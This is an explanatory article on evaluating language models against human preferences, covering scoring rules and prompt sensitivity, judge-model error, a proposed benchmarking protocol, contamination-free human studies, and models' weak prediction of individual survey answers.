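A model can give the same answer in different words, and a rigid scoring rule may accept only one wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such rules explain much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored most of the benchmarks twice, once with conventional rules and once by having another model judge whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

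On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with the rules and 0.5 with the judge. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table shows how well the rankings of the same four open models correlated between templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
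| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

For these three benchmarks, the conventional rule compared the probabilities of the answer options, while the judge scored the model's written response. The two methods therefore differed in how they elicited answers as well as in how they scored them. On mathematics problems, where the rules could match equivalent expressions, they produced rankings as stable as the judge's (0.96).

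Even with good scoring, results remained somewhat sensitive to the template. Human checkers found that a model's answers across the 12 templates were either all right or all wrong on 73 percent of questions, and mixed on the other 27 percent.

The argument applies only partly to choices without a correct answer. A judge can't compare a moral choice with an answer key, but it can still identify which option a model chose. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of obtaining answers from ten open models on political surveys in the United States and Germany. They listed the options with or without letters and in either order, and measured how consistent the answers stayed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

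| Method | 7–8 billion parameters | 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Choice restricted to valid options | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free answer, classified afterwards | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Better elicitation removes much of the instability in large models, as Hua and colleagues would expect. It helps less in smaller models, and no method scored above 0.34 for those with one to three billion parameters.

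Models' answers also seem to be less stable on questions of opinion than on questions of fact. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four model families on three sets each of factual questions and questions about opinions and values. They matched numbers and symbols to the options those stood for, so a change from "A" to "1" didn't count as a new answer. On average, 84.9 percent of prompt variants produced the most common answer to a factual question, compared with 78.7 percent for an opinion question.

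Changing the option order had by far the largest effect, with consistency of 48.5 percent on factual items and 32.8 percent on opinions, but these figures are doubtful. It is unclear from the article whether the researchers matched letters back to their options after shuffling them. If they didn't, a model that always chose the same option would count as inconsistent, which could explain the low consistency on factual items. Without the order changes, consistency averages about 91 percent on factual items and 86 percent on opinions, so the gap between them remains but is slightly smaller.

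A plausible reason for the gap is that opinion items include more close questions, where wording matters most. Better scoring can't remove this sensitivity to wording.

Using a judge to read free answers also adds a source of error. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers have to measure how sensitive the judge is to prompts instead of assuming that this sensitivity is harmless. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same material on qualities such as integrity. On average, only 34.4 percent of the variation in scores came from differences in the material. Another 33.4 percent came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the rest was mostly disagreement about particular cases. Identifying which option a model chose is easier than rating integrity, but benchmark designers should still check a sample of the judge's readings against human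 ones.

### A protocol

Standards for running benchmarks are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for public comments on draft guidance until March 2026. For benchmarks of agreement with human choices, the evidence supports these steps:

1. Decide what the score is for and choose the metric before running any models. A survey forecast needs a distance between distributions. A travel assistant's own choices may need a different measure, such as the extra price it would pay for a room with a view, which Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*
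2. Write about ten prompts that vary the wording, layout, labels and option order, and give every model the same ones. Test rewordings that change people's choices separately.
3. Compare at least two elicitation methods. Ahnert and colleagues found that stated distributions worked well for groups on all four surveys, while restricting the choice to valid options was usually best for predicting individuals.
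4. Use a dated model version, record all the settings and keep the raw answers.
5. Report the share of invalid answers for each model and prompt. Give the score both with those answers left out and with them counted as failures, because a model may refuse the very items on which it would disagree with people.
6. Show a uniform guess and a human ceiling next to the models' scores. Ahnert and colleagues estimated the ceiling for groups by repeatedly drawing a third of the respondents. For individuals, they used a conventional statistical model trained on other respondents.
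7. Choose prompts and settings on one part of the data, then confirm the result on new items and new people. The configuration that almost perfectly matched one half of Cummins's sample failed on the other half.
8. Report how often the ranking changes across prompts and across random resamples of the items and people.

The last step gives readers information that an average leaves out. With the 6-point interaction from the earlier example, a model with a true lead of 5 points would come first on only about seven out of ten prompts.

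Fixing the prompts in advance also prevents developers from picking the one that gives their model the highest score. The best of ten equally good prompts would score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 9 points in the same example. Messing applied this reasoning to Chatbot Arena, where Meta had tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 before launch. If a developer published only the best of 27 equally good versions, the model's rating would rise by an expected 56 points with one judge and one prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the expected rise to 32 points.

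A benchmark can use several prompts without extra model calls by splitting the items among them, though this gives a noisier score for each prompt. A small pilot in which every model answers the same items with every prompt can show whether prompts or items contribute more error. On a safety benchmark, Messing projected that three prompts and three judges would halve the standard error at nine times the original cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost.

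### Human results that no model has seen

A new set of items doesn't help if the human results are already in a model's training data. One solution is to keep the test data secret, as NIST does in an evaluation programme that PYMNTS reported in July 2026. Another is to test the model before the human results come out.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues took the second approach in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026). They wrote 28 life stories of a few paragraphs each and varied details such as income and age at death. In each question, people read two stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans. The researchers gave the same pairs to a dated snapshot of GPT-5.4 before publishing the survey or its results.

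| Choices compared | Correlation | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 answering directly, and a person | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 reasoning first, and a person | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. It could not have copied the results, so this is good evidence that models can learn about human preferences from ordinary writing. It may still have drawn on published research about similar trade-offs. Later models may train on the published results, so they could score well by copying.

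GPT-5.4 matched a person's choices more often than another person did, but this doesn't mean it understood individuals better. The more popular story in a pair typically got an estimated 71 percent of the choices, so always choosing that story would have matched a random person more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The choice of metric again changed which configuration did better. Reasoning before answering improved GPT-5.4's predictions of human choices but made its trade-offs less human-like. Its direct answers implied a value for a longer life, measured in income, that was within 50 percent of the value implied by people's choices. With reasoning, the gap was larger and statistically significant. However, the order of the two stories affected GPT-5.4's direct answers about five times as much as it affected people's choices, and in the opposite direction.

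Giving GPT-5.4 a respondent's age, gender, family situation and attitudes did not meaningfully improve the results.

### What group scores miss about individuals

A model can predict the average answer to every question and still predict almost nothing about how people differ from one another. Suppose the average answer on a scale from 0 to 100 is 60 and one person answers 80. A model that predicts 60 for everyone misses that person's entire deviation of +20.

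Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much of this individual variation models predict. They subtracted each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the two sets of differences. They also scored the original predictions against a baseline that predicted each person's answer as the average of other people's answers to the same question.

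| Dataset and model | Accuracy: model / average answer | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 18 studies with the same participants, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 / 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, a survey of 2,058 people, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 / 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 / 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies, Qwen2.5 trained on other studies | 71.4 / 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline had an advantage because it used other people's answers to the same questions, which the models did not see. But it used no information about the person and still scored higher than the models on every dataset. An accuracy of 75 is therefore not evidence that a model can tell people apart.

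Human inconsistency doesn't explain the low percentages. The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2 percent of the individual variation was stable. GPT-4.1-mini's predictions accounted for 5.3 percent of the individual variation, less than a tenth of the stable part. Most of that stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone supports one policy far more than most people do but has typical views on everything else.

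More personal information helped GPT-4.1 only a little. In the 18 studies, its predictions explained 0.1 percent of the variation with no personal details, 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the person's full record from earlier surveys. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0 percent, although it could also learn from other participants' answers to each question.

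Training on human answers made the predictions look more realistic without making them more accurate for individuals. After GPT-4.1 was trained on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but the share of variation it explained through people's views on specific questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent.

Group-level scores can't detect this failure. Shuffling the predictions for each question among the participants leaves the group's average and distribution unchanged. But when Ahn and colleagues reassigned GPT-4.1's predictions to other participants in the same study, the individual variation the predictions explained fell from 4.4 percent to less than 0.04 percent.
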